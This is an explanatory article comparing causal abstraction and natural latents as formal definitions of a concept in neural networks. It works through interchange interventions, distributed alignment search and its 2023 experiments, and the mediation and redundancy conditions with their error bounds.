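# Causal abstraction and natural latents: two formal definitions of a concept, and why one produced working methods first

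## What it means to define a concept formally

Causal abstraction and natural latents are two mathematical theories of what it takes for a mind or a machine to have a concept. Researchers developed both largely with artificial neural networks in mind. These are programs that turn an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic, using numbers learned from data rather than set by a programmer. Under causal abstraction, a network has a concept when changing the matching part of the network has the same effect that changing the concept would have. Under the natural latents theory, a concept is a variable that must appear in every model that explains the same data in a certain way.

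A network (or a person) can behave as though it has the concept "these two things are equal", or the concept "temperature", but it is hard to say exactly what having the concept means. Both definitions address this difficulty. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a small network on an equality task with four objects, w, x, y and z. The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does, and "false" if only one pair matches. The trained network makes no mistakes. A person would probably compare w with x, then y with z, then check whether the two results agree, and the network may do the same. But if the objects come in just three shapes, there are only 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs, and a printed table of the 81 answers would also make no mistakes, even though nothing in it stands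 for "w equals x". Since the table and the person give identical answers, no test of answers can distinguish them, so a definition of having the concept has to mention something besides the answers.

A litre of gas holds about 10²² molecules. Nobody reasons about them one by one; people use temperature and pressure instead, and statistical physics explains why they can. Other summaries look just as useful but fail. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of total cholesterol. According to the medical consensus it cites, LDL cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease and HDL cholesterol lowers it. Two diets can therefore raise total cholesterol by the same amount but have opposite effects on the heart, and studies that treated the total as a cause reached contradictory conclusions. Total cholesterol is a bad concept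 for reasoning about heart disease, even though it is well defined and measurable.

### Use and convergence

Asking whether a system has a concept can mean asking whether the system computes with that concept to reach an answer, or whether a different mind that learned about the same world would have it too. A definition may settle only one of these questions.

For the equality network, the question of use is whether it compares w with x. Answering that requires looking inside that network. What other networks do is irrelevant, and perhaps no other network with the same training works that way.

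The gas is the better example of convergence. In *The Plan* (2025), John Wentworth, who works on the theory of natural latents, describes molecules bouncing around in a box. Each collision multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities. After a short time, the only information that still helps anyone predict the gas is its total energy (or, equivalently, its temperature), the number of particles and the volume. This is a fact about the gas, so it holds for a human, an alien or a superintelligence. Because the argument doesn't examine the inside of any observer, it can't establish whether a particular network, such as one that labels photographs of steam engines, uses temperature.

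Convergence is not automatic either. Two models can make exactly the same predictions and have entirely different internal structures, an obstacle that *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) takes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Wentworth's essay *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives a toy example. Alice explains a string of numbers as rolls of one biased die. Bob fits the same numbers with a big, messy neural network, and they offer the same odds on every bet. Does anything in Bob's network correspond to the bias of Alice's die?

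Concepts do seem to converge a good deal in practice. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be hard if they had to work out the range of possible meanings at the same time. They also cite engineers' success in grafting and merging separate neural networks. But they found that a guarantee was lacking, meaning a condition on Alice's concept under which Bob must have it too.

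### Causal models, interventions and activations

A causal model is a set of variables with rules that fix each variable's value from the values of others. Rubenstein and colleagues give one for a room with two light bulbs and a window. B₁ and B₂ record whether each bulb is on, and L records whether there is light in the room. L equals 1 if either bulb is on or daylight comes in, and 0 otherwise. If each of the three sources gives light half the time, independently of the others, the room is light 7/8 of the time.

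An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and lets everything downstream respond. Removing the first bulb sets B₁ to 0, which leaves the room light 3/4 of the time, or 1/2 if both bulbs are removed. Intervening is different from observing. Someone who sees that the room is dark learns that both bulbs are off, but forcing L to 0 in the model, by replacing its rule with 0, gives no information about the bulbs, which are still on half the time.

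The person's way of doing the equality task is also a causal model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) represents it with four inputs, two intermediate variables and an output. Y₁ is true when the first pair of shapes matches, Y₂ is true when the second pair matches, and the output Z is true when Y₁ and Y₂ agree. With four pentagons as inputs, all three are true. If the second pair is changed to a triangle and a square, Y₂ becomes false while Y₁ stays true, so Z is false. But if Y₁ is then forced to false, it agrees with Y₂, and Z becomes true. The same intervention can't be made on the printed table, because the table has no Y₁.

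A neural network is also a causal model, usually a very large one. Its variables include its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. The smallest example in the paper by Geiger and colleagues is a network with two inputs and two activations that computes logical "and". A positive output means "true". On the input (0, 1), the activations are −0.34 and 0.94. The network adds them, subtracts 1.8 and gets −1.2, which correctly means "false". Setting the first activation to 1.34 and leaving the second unchanged raises the output to 0.48, which means "true".

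That flip calls for a little caution, because the first activation never reaches 1.34 when the network runs by itself. Across the four possible inputs, it takes only the values −0.34, 0, 0.60 and 0.94. Researchers usually copy in a value that the network had on another input, which is called an interchange intervention.

The network is then a detailed, low-level causal model of the task, and the person's method is a short, high-level one. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example in which a high-level model is faithful for some interventions but has no clear way to represent others. In the low-level model, 99 voters decide on a proposition after a campaign that can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The high-level model replaces the voters with the vote totals of three groups, each made up of 33 voters who respond to the advertisements alike,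 and records who won. This works as long as the only interventions are on the advertisements. But if someone forces voter 3 to vote yes, it is unclear how to change the group totals to match.

### Latent variables, entropy and KL divergence

The natural latents theory relies more on probability than on intervention. A latent variable is an unobserved variable in a model that helps explain the observations. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it twice in plain view. The latent variable is which coin they drew.

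Before any flip, the second flip has a 50% chance of heads. If the first flip lands heads, that chance rises to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), because the result is evidence about which coin it is. But for someone who already knows it is the 90% coin, the chance is 90% however the first flip lands. This is conditional independence: two variables are correlated, but once a third is known, neither gives any further information about the other.

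Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable whose values have probabilities p, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, a flip of the 90% coin has about 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has 0. In the trick-coin example, an onlooker starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which coin is in play and has about 0.47 bits left after one flip. If that uncertainty reached zero, the flips would determine which coin is in play.

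Wentworth and Lorell work out a larger case. A coin has an unknown bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes which face came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Before any flips, the uncertainty about the first batch's majority face is about 1 bit. An observer who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that face on average, mostly from coins so close to fair that either face could have been the majority.

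The last tool is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how badly one probability distribution, Q, fits another, P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

KL divergence is zero when two distributions P and Q are the same, and it grows when Q gives a low probability to things that happen often under P. To test a structure, let P be the true distribution and Q the closest one that the structure permits. The two flips of the trick coin come out as two heads 41% of the time, two tails 41% of the time, and each mixed order 9% of the time. If the structure is "the flips are independent", the best Q gives 25% to each outcome, and the divergence is 0.32 bits. If the structure is "the flips are independent given which coin it was", the divergence is zero. Wentworth and Lorell use KL divergence to measure error throughout their theory. They need a measure of error because the interesting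 cases usually satisfy their conditions only approximately.

### The two groups

Work on causal abstraction in neural networks comes mainly from a group at Stanford University around Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts, Noah Goodman and Zhengxuan Wu. Their field is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a network does as an algorithm people can follow. Geiger and colleagues want causal abstraction to be the field's common language, and other researchers have taken it up. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) treats it as the formal account of what it means for a vector of activations to carry a concept. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses it to argue that the language model Llama adds in base 10 when it reasons about cyclic concepts.

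Natural latents are the work of Wentworth and David Lorell, who post much of their research on the internet forum LessWrong and have had grants from the Long Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The theory is based on what Wentworth calls the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that most human concepts summarise the information about one chunk of the world that matters far away from it, and that many kinds of mind converge on roughly the same summaries. He is interested in this because of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. People want things like the welfare of their friends, and "friend" is a variable in a human's model of the world, so an AI system would need some counterpart of it. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?* he describes reducing a network to a simpler equivalent circuit as the conceptually easy kind of interpretability.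 He considers it harder and more valuable to match what is inside the network to things outside it that humans also represent.

Both lines draw on work from 2017 to 2019 on simplifying causal models, notably by Rubenstein and colleagues and by Beckers and Halpern. These researchers looked for maps between models that respect interventions, a requirement that Zennaro (2022) calls interventional consistency in *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*. The Stanford group generalises their definitions, while Wentworth's essay series *Abstraction 2020* includes several pieces on causal abstraction, among them a review of Beckers and Halpern.

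### Where they part

Geiger and colleagues define a concept relative to one system and a high-level model of that system. Wentworth and Lorell define it relative to a set of observations and a way of dividing them into parts, without reference to the internals of any particular system. So there is no reason to expect the two definitions to agree on every variable, even one as simple as "w equals x".

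The two approaches also rely on different evidence. Causal abstraction is evaluated with a score, the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. Researchers dispute how much a high score proves. According to *PLOT* (2026), a high score supports a proposed match on the input pairs tested but does not by itself establish an abstraction. *Parasite Features* (2026) concerns causal abstractions that run through spurious pathways in a network. For natural latents, Wentworth and Lorell rely on proofs, but it is uncertain whether everyday concepts such as "tree" meet the proofs' conditions. Wentworth expects such concepts to need more complicated structures with several latents.

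The two theories also differ in whether a person proposes the concept, which probably has a lot to do with why one yielded a working method first. In the usual causal abstraction analysis, a researcher writes down a candidate algorithm and searches the network for it, though *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) tries to do without the expert's proposal. Wentworth and Lorell want the structure of the observations to determine the concept, without anyone proposing a candidate.

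Wentworth also disagrees with Geiger and colleagues about whether theory should come first. He argues in *The Plan* that engineering mostly goes well where the theory is already solid, and that trial and error rarely gets far until theory has narrowed the search. Geiger and colleagues expect theory and applied work to help each other, because researchers can measure and change every small part of a network exactly, which they can't do with the weather, a brain or an economy. This lets them strictly test claims about the network's structure by experiment.

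## Causal abstraction: a concept is a variable that can be swapped

One easier way to look for "w equals x" inside a network than intervening on it is to train a second, simple model, called a probe, to read the concept off the activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is there. But as Geiger and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction*, the network may not use that information to produce its output, much as a car's odometer records distance without helping to turn the wheels. The case for causal abstraction starts from this limitation.

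Researchers also delete activations, for instance by setting them to zero, and see how the network's behavior changes. This can show that a network relies on a concept, but not how it uses the concept's different values. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to a network's answers near one input, uses only inputs and outputs. It gives the same explanation for any two systems that behave alike, so it can't distinguish the person who compares shapes from the printed table of answers.

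Causal abstraction also requires that changing the part of the network that supposedly holds "w equals x" changes the output as the person's method predicts. The high-level model fixes the expected output for each swap in advance, so each swap can show that the hypothesis is wrong. A correct hypothesis also gives some control over the network, because someone who knows where the network stores a variable can set it.

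Rubenstein and colleagues argue that when interventions have matching effects at the two levels, the high-level variables count as causes themselves, not only as functions of the "true" causes. They argue that a statement like "raising temperature increases pressure" is meaningful only when this condition holds.

### Intervening and summarising in either order

The formal definition grew out of what Rubenstein and colleagues call an exact transformation. It needs two functions. The alignment map, τ, turns each state of the low-level model into a state of the high-level model. For a gas, it would take the positions and velocities of all the molecules and return a temperature and a pressure. The other function, ω, translates interventions, so ω(i) is the high-level counterpart of the low-level intervention i. The high-level model H is an exact transformation of the low-level model L if, for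 every allowed intervention i,

τ(P_L^do(i)) = P_H^do(ω(i))

P_L^do(i) is the probability distribution over the low-level model's states after intervention i. On the left side, we intervene and then summarise. We heat the gas, work out the new motion of every molecule, and compute the temperature and pressure from those motions. On the right side, we summarise and then intervene. We translate "heat the gas" into "raise the temperature" and use the high-level model to compute the pressure. Both sides must give the same distribution over temperature and pressure.

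For neural networks, Geiger and colleagues drop the probabilities, since they treat a network as a deterministic calculation:

τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

Solve(L_i) is the full list of values that the network's variables take once intervention i is in force.

Total cholesterol fails this condition. Adding LDL and adding the same amount of HDL have opposite effects, but both translate to "raise total cholesterol by this much", and the high-level model can't assign both effects to that one intervention.

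Adding or averaging quantities sometimes works. Rubenstein and colleagues consider one set of quantities that linearly influences a second set, with interventions that set all of the first, all of the second, or both. They prove that a model containing only the two averages is an exact transformation if every quantity in the first set has the same total influence on the second. LDL and HDL have opposite effects, so they are far from meeting this condition.

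The function ω must also preserve how interventions build on one another: if one low-level intervention extends another, as removing two light bulbs extends removing one, their high-level counterparts must be related in the same way. Without this rule, some odd matches would be allowed. Suppose X₂ always equals −X₁, and the high-level model keeps only their sum. The sum is 0 without any intervention, so ω could map doing nothing at the low level to forcing the sum to 0 at the high level.

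### Closing the loopholes

Beckers and Halpern showed that exact transformation is still far too permissive. For example, two unrelated models, one of the weather and one of a chess game, might each allow no interventions and have only one possible starting condition. If the alignment map sends every state of the weather to the one state of the chess game that occurs, the equation holds. A similar map works in the other direction, so each model counts as a summary of the other.

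They first require a match for every probability distribution over the low-level model's starting conditions, so that nobody can pick a convenient one. This isn't enough. For example, suppose X₂ copies X₁ in one model, while the two variables are unrelated in another. If people may only set X₁ in the first model, and may only set both variables to the same value in the second, the models behave alike and each again passes as a summary of the other. They match because ω translates "set X₁ to 0" as "set X₁ and X₂ to 0", even though τ leaves every state unchanged.

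So Beckers and Halpern derive ω from τ instead of letting it be chosen freely. They take all the low-level states compatible with an intervention and apply τ to each. If the results are exactly the states compatible with some high-level intervention, that high-level intervention is the counterpart. Otherwise there is none. In the voting example, the high-level model keeps only the totals of three groups of 33 voters. Forcing the votes of all 33 voters in a group fixes the group's total, so this intervention has a counterpart. Forcing only voter 3 to vote yes leaves the group's total anywhere between 1 and 33. No intervention on the totals leaves exactly that range open, so this one has no counterpart.

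With ω fixed in this way, H is a τ-abstraction of L under three conditions:

- The alignment map τ reaches every high-level state, so the summary can't contain possibilities that the original lacks.
- The interventions allowed on H are exactly the counterparts of those allowed on L.
- Some map from the low-level starting conditions onto the high-level ones makes the two routes agree for every starting condition and every allowed intervention.

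A strong τ-abstraction also needs a low-level counterpart for every possible high-level intervention, and it must stay correct for every low-level intervention that ω can translate. Beckers and Halpern give the example of an object with mass m, velocity v and height h above the ground. The high-level model keeps only its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. Setting only the mass still allows every combination of energies, so ω translates this intervention to "do nothing", even though changing the mass at a given speed and height changes the energies. The energies are therefore not a strong τ-abstraction, although they are a τ-abstraction if every intervention sets all three low-level variables at once.

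Constructive abstraction, which Beckers and Halpern expect to be the most useful version in practice, also requires the low-level variables to divide into separate groups, one for each high-level variable and one for variables left out of the summary. Each high-level variable must depend only on its own group. The two energies fail this requirement too, because both depend on the mass. A neural network has the same problem if a single neuron carries part of two concepts.

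### Swapping values between inputs

Nobody can try every intervention on a network, and most values an activation could take correspond to nothing in the high-level model. Geiger and colleagues therefore test with interchange interventions, which use two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the source, records the activations that supposedly represent some high-level variable, and then runs the network on the base while holding those activations at the recorded values. The researcher makes the corresponding swap in the high-level model, and its output should match the network's.

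In the equality task, let the base input be pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". Let the source input be square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. Only the second pair matches, so the answer is again "false". Copying Y₂ ("the second pair matches") from the source into the base gives the high-level model two matching pairs, so its answer becomes "true". If a network stores Y₂ in some group of activations, copying that group from the source run into the base run should also change the network's answer to "true". The network can't produce "true" by repeating its answer to either input, because both answers were "false".

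The group's activations on an input stand for whatever value Y₂ has on that input, so the researcher doesn't have to decide beforehand which activations mean "match". If two inputs produce the same activations in the group but different values of Y₂, the proposed correspondence fails immediately.

Geiger and colleagues check one small case completely. They set a network's weights by hand so that four neurons in its first layer compare the first pair and four others compare the second. The network and the high-level model agree on all 6,561 combinations of a base and one source that the 81 inputs allow, and on all 531,441 of a base and two sources.

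Trained networks seldom do this well, so researchers report the share of swaps that come out as predicted, called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). With N possible inputs and k sources per swap,

IIA = (1 / N^(k+1)) Σ 1[network's output after the swap = high-level model's output after the swap]

The sum runs over every choice of a base and k sources, and 1[…] equals 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 when they don't. If every source is the same input as the base, the swaps change nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

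IIA is an average and compares only outputs. Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Halpern had earlier proposed a stricter measure, the largest error any intervention produces. The average and the worst case can differ widely even in a tiny network.

### A network that computes "and"

The "and" network described earlier comes from the paper in which Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, and it is small enough to work through by hand. In the high-level model, V₁ copies the first input, V₂ copies the second, and the output is true if both are true. The network represents true as 1 and false as 0, and computes

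h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

The hidden layer is simply the pair of inputs, rotated by 20 degrees.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | +0.08 | true |

The network is right on all four inputs, but one swap refutes the natural guess that h₁ stands for V₁ and h₂ stands for V₂. The swap uses (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and replaces the base's value of the first variable with the source's. In the high-level model, V₁ becomes true and V₂ was already true, so the output is true. In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94, so the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false".

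The swap failed because each neuron carries part of both inputs. When the first input is true, it contributes 0.94 to h₁ and 0.34 to h₂, but the swap updated only h₁ and left h₂ as it was for a false first input. The missing 0.34 is the difference between −0.26 and the +0.08 that the network outputs when both inputs are true.

An average score would barely register this failure. Swapping h₁ across all 16 pairs of a base and a source gives the predicted output 15 times, an IIA of 94%. The high-level model's answer is "false" in 12 of the 16 cases, so even a network that output "false" every time would score 75%. (In their larger experiment on the equality task, Geiger and colleagues balance the two answers, so guessing scores 50%.)

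Now rotate the activations back by 20 degrees before swapping anything:

y₁ = h₁ cos 20° + h₂ sin 20°

y₂ = −h₁ sin 20° + h₂ cos 20°

These new coordinates equal the original inputs, x₁ and x₂. The base has y = (0, 1) and the source has y = (1, 1), so swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 1). Rotating forward again gives h = (0.60, 1.28), and the output is +0.08, which means "true". With this alignment map, all 16 pairs agree, and so do the swaps of the second coordinate, so the IIA is 100%.

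The two tests used the same network and differed only in the axes used to describe its hidden layer. A researcher who searched only whole neurons would have wrongly concluded that this network does not implement the high-level model. There was no good reason to expect concepts to line up with single neurons. Geiger and colleagues draw on Paul Smolensky and others, who argued in the 1980s that a network represents a concept as a pattern across many neurons, each of which takes part in several patterns.

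### Distributed alignment search

You can see which rotation to undo in the "and" network by reading its weights, but this doesn't work for a layer of several hundred neurons, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation from examples.

1. Train a network on the task and freeze it. None of its weights change after this point.
2. Write down a high-level model, choose a layer of the network, and decide how many dimensions of that layer each high-level variable will get.
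3. Generate training examples. Each has a base, one or more sources, a choice of which variables to swap, and the output that the high-level model gives after the swap.
4. Start with some orthogonal matrix R. Multiplying a list of activations by such a matrix rotates it (or reflects it) without stretching it, and the inverse matrix R⁻¹ undoes the change.
5. Run the network on the base and the source. Rotate both sets of activations with R, overwrite the base's coordinates for the chosen variable with the source's, rotate back with R⁻¹, and let the rest of the network run.
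6. Compare the network's output with the high-level model's. The loss is cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the predicted answer a low probability. Adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the loss, and repeat from step 5 with new examples.

For one source s and a base b, the activations after the swap are

h′ = R⁻¹ [P₀ R h(b) + P₁ R h(s)]

P₁ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the others to zero, and P₀ does the reverse.

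The target in step 6 is the answer that would follow from the swap, which is often wrong for both inputs. For the pentagons and triangles above, DAS would adjust R towards a rotation under which two "false" inputs combine to give "true".

The rotation also makes the search much faster because it can be adjusted in tiny steps, which lets gradient descent improve it. A neuron is either in a group or out of it, so a search over groups of neurons has to try each group separately. Geiger and colleagues estimate that trying every set of 16 neurons in a layer of 32 would take about 600 million seconds, or 19 years, while DAS took 502 seconds.

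People still choose the layer and the number of dimensions, usually by trying a few values and comparing scores. They also supply the high-level model. If that model is wrong, DAS still returns the best rotation for it, ideally with a low IIA. They must also have a task for which they can produce many inputs with known values of the high-level variables.

Using only rotations is also a choice. If a network stored a concept along a curve, no rotation would isolate it perfectly. Geiger and colleagues noted that any reversible, differentiable function could replace R, but they expected such functions to be hard to find in practice and seldom necessary.

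### The two experiments of 2023

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on the equality task. They represented each object as a list of random numbers and trained networks with three layers of 16 or 32 neurons. The networks made no mistakes, even on objects absent from the training data. The researchers then used DAS to test three high-level models that also solve the task perfectly. The first computes both comparisons, "w equals x" and "y equals z", as intermediate steps. The second computes only "w equals x" as an intermediate step. The third stores the identity of w and computes everything else in the final step.

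| High-level variables | DAS | Brute-force search | Closest neuron-aligned map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| "w equals x" only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of w | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The table gives the best IIA in the networks' first layer. The neuron-aligned map in the last column replaces the rotation that DAS learned with the nearest assignment of whole neurons. It scores 0.73, higher than the 0.60 from the brute-force search, which looked only at blocks of neighbouring neurons to save time. So 0.60 is not the best that any grouping of neurons could do, though it is far below 1.00.

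The perfect score came from a layer of 16 neurons with 8 dimensions for each variable, so the two variables together filled the layer. The score was 0.97 with two dimensions each and 0.88 with one. It never exceeded 0.67 in the second layer and was close to chance in the third, presumably because the network had by then merged the two comparisons into a single answer. Each score is the best of three runs, measured on the examples DAS had trained on.

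Part of a network could also score 1.00 by storing w and x side by side without ever comparing them. Copying that part from another input would carry over both objects, so it would pass every swap test for "w equals x" as long as later layers did the comparing. To rule this out, Geiger and colleagues searched inside the dimensions that DAS had found for "w equals x", looking for a smaller part that held the identity of w. The best IIA was 0.51, no better than chance. They conclude that the network keeps the result of the comparison separately from the objects, as the person's method does.

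Their other experiment used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and the extra search gave a different result. Each example was a pair of sentences that differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". Negation reverses the direction of the implication, because people who are not playing sitars may still be playing other instruments. The high-level model had one variable for whether the first word implies the second (as "taxi" implies "car") and another for whether the sentences contain a negation, which flips the answer.

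BERT made no mistakes after further training on this task. Geiger and colleagues applied the rotation only to the activations for the marker at the start of the input, from which BERT produces its answer. A rotation over all the words of a sentence would have been too large to learn. In the ninth of twelve layers, with 256 of the 768 dimensions for each variable, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00. The closest neuron-aligned map scored 0.51.

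But when they searched inside the dimensions for "the first word implies the second", they found parts that held the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The apparent relation between "taxi" and "car" was closer to a record with "taxi" in one field and "car" in the other. Later layers evidently worked out the relation from this record, but nothing showed that BERT had done so by that point. An IIA of 1.00 therefore means that a part of the network determines the variable's value for everything downstream. That part may still contain much more than the variable, or only the information needed to compute it.

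The contrast between the two experiments would not have shown up without the extra search, which requires a researcher to suspect a particular set of ingredients and test for it. (Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks as a control, and the score rose above chance when the layers were very wide.)

### What the 2025 theory adds

DAS relied on an operation that the older theory did not cover. In constructive abstraction, each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, and an ordinary intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. DAS instead overwrites some directions in a layer, which can change every neuron there while leaving part of each neuron's value dependent on the base input. The journal version of *Causal Abstraction*, which Geiger and colleagues published in May 2025, extends the theory to cover such operations.

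Geiger and colleagues begin with a very broad kind of intervention, called an interventional, which takes a model's existing rules and returns new ones. This is too permissive on its own. For example, one interventional reverses whatever value a variable would have had, so applying it twice has no effect. With ordinary interventions, by contrast, the second setting of a variable replaces the first, and the order doesn't matter when setting different variables. They call a family of operations with these two properties an intervention algebra, and prove that any such family behaves exactly like ordinary interventions on some set of variables, even if these are not the variables the model started with.

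In their example with whole numbers, a model has a variable with the value 472, and each available operation fixes one digit. Fixing the tens digit at 3 gives 432. Fixing the tens and units digits in either order gives the same result, and fixing the tens digit twice keeps only the later choice. So each digit acts as a variable that can be set independently, although the original model contains only the whole number. The directions that DAS finds are like the digits, and the neurons are like the whole number.

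Formally, DAS combines two steps. The first is the rotation, which is a bijective translation, meaning a reversible recoding of the network. Geiger and colleagues prove that every such recoding is an exact transformation. The second step applies constructive abstraction to the recoded network. In the "and" network, the recoding replaces h₁ and h₂ with y₁ and y₂, so V₁ and V₂ each have their own coordinate.

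They also show that any alignment used in constructive abstraction breaks down into three simple operations: ignoring some variables, merging groups of variables into one, and merging values. For the equality network with hand-set weights, this means ignoring the neurons with no high-level counterpart, merging four neurons into Y₁, and treating every set of activations that occurs with a matching pair as the single value "true".

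Causal abstraction also provides a general way to score approximate matches. A researcher chooses how to measure the similarity between two outcomes, how much weight to give each intervention, and how to combine the results into a number. IIA is the special case where similarity means "same output" and the results are averaged. A researcher worried about safety could instead require a perfect match on one dangerous class of inputs and tolerate errors elsewhere.

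Several other interpretability methods are special cases of causal abstraction. Deleting activations is equivalent to testing a high-level model with an input, an output and a switch for whether the deletion has happened. Sparse autoencoders, which recode activations as a much longer list of mostly zero numbers, would be bijective translations if they reconstructed the original activations perfectly, but in practice they never do. Steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its output in a chosen way, also fits the framework. But Geiger and colleagues warn that steering may show how to control a network without showing how the network computes its output, since it can push activations to values that no input produces.

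The new theory leaves out the probabilities that Rubenstein and colleagues included in theirs, so it is narrower in that respect. It is also broader than its predecessors, because it allows any reversible recoding, however complicated, and not only rotations. Geiger and colleagues worry that assuming rotations are enough could hide real structure, and they cite "onion" representations in small recurrent networks, which a linear method can't separate. They want experiments to decide which recoding is useful for a given network.

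## Natural latents: a concept is a variable that other models must contain

To run an interchange intervention, a researcher has to overwrite a network's internal activations. Often that kind of access is impossible. A scientist who wants today's concepts to survive in later theories can't inspect theories that don't exist yet, although some concepts do survive. Wentworth and Lorell note, for example, that general relativity has to reduce to Newtonian gravity in the appropriate limit. Two people without a common language can't inspect each other's mental models either. Wentworth and Lorell therefore ask how much Alice can establish about Bob's concepts from her own model, without looking at his.

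Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same two observables, X₁ and X₂. These might be two batches of coin flips, or the air at two ends of a room. Both models give the same probability to every pair of values, but Alice explains the connection between the observables with a latent variable A, and Bob explains it with a different latent variable B. All Alice knows about B is that it accounts for the whole connection. When can she be sure that A is a function of B, so that anyone who knew the value of B could work out the value of A?

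If she can be sure of this for every B that Bob might have, then Bob must have her concept, whatever he calls it and however he arrived at it. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee exactly when A is a natural latent.

### Mediation and redundancy

A natural latent has to meet two conditions. The first is mediation. A variable M mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent of each other once someone knows M:

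P(X₁, X₂ | M) = P(X₁ | M) · P(X₂ | M)

For the two trick coins (90% and 10% heads), "which coin it is" mediates between the flips. When mediation holds only approximately, Wentworth and Lorell measure the error with the KL divergence between the true distribution and the closest one in which M mediates. This divergence equals the conditional mutual information I(X₁; X₂ | M), the average number of bits by which learning X₁ reduces uncertainty about X₂ when M is already known.

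The second condition is redundancy. A variable R is redundant if either observable is enough to work it out:

R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell's example is a photograph of a bicycle cut into small patches, any one of which is enough to tell the bicycle's colour. The errors here are H(R | X₁) and H(R | X₂), the uncertainty about R that remains after seeing only one observable. These are also KL divergences, because if X₁ fixes R, then X₁ mediates between R and a second copy of R, and the error in that statement is exactly H(R | X₁). Both conditions therefore have errors in bits, which can be added.

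Either condition is easy to meet alone. A complete record of both observables mediates between them, and so does a variable that records which coin it is and the rainfall in Honolulu. A constant is redundant because its value is known without seeing either observable. Requiring both conditions tightly limits what a variable can contain, since mediation alone permits too much information and a variable can be redundant while containing too little.

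The trick coins show how the two errors trade off. The table gives the mediation error followed by the larger of the two redundancy errors, both in bits. In the middle column each observable is a single flip, and in the last column each is a batch of ten flips of the same coin.

| Candidate latent | Two single flips | Two batches of ten flips |
|---|---|---|
| Which coin it is | 0 and 0.47 | 0 and 0.003 |
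| The first observable itself | 0 and 0.68 | 0 and 4.7 |
| A constant | 0.32 and 0 | 0.99 and 0 |

With single flips, every candidate has a substantial error. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point about two flips of a coin of unknown bias, which have no good approximate natural latent because they are too little data to identify the bias. If the coins stay the same but each observable is a batch of ten flips, either batch almost always identifies the coin, so "which coin it is" becomes a very good natural latent.

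### A mediator fixes every redundant variable

The theory is based on the theorem that if M mediates between X₁ and X₂, and R is redundant over them, then R is a function of M.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate it with two well-separated chunks of a gas in equilibrium. The pressure and temperature together mediate between the chunks. Whether the gas is hotter than 50°C is redundant, because a thermometer in either chunk would show it. Anyone who knows the pressure and temperature also knows whether the gas is hotter than 50°C. They suggest picturing M as a pipe that carries all the information passing between X₁ and X₂, so any information found at both ends must have gone through the pipe.

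The exact proof starts by fixing a value of M. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. By redundancy, both equal R, so they always equal each other. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant. R therefore has just one possible value for each value of M, which makes it a function of M.

Both conditions usually hold only approximately, so the theorem needs a version that allows for approximation errors. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* replaces Wentworth and Lorell's diagrams with a short calculation using entropies. The following argument takes the same approach.

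1. Split the uncertainty about R that remains after learning M into the part that X₁ would remove and the part that it wouldn't: H(R | M) = I(R; X₁ | M) + H(R | M, X₁).
2. The second part is at most H(R | X₁), because learning M as well can't increase the uncertainty on average.
3. The first part is at most the information that X₁ gives about X₂ and R together, which is I(X₁; X₂ | M) + I(X₁; R | M, X₂).
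4. The last of these terms is at most H(R | X₂), because X₁ can't remove more uncertainty about R than X₂ has left.

Adding these up gives

H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂)

So once M is known, the remaining uncertainty about R is at most the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors. If the mediation error is at most ε_med and each redundancy error is at most ε_red, the bound is ε_med + 2ε_red.

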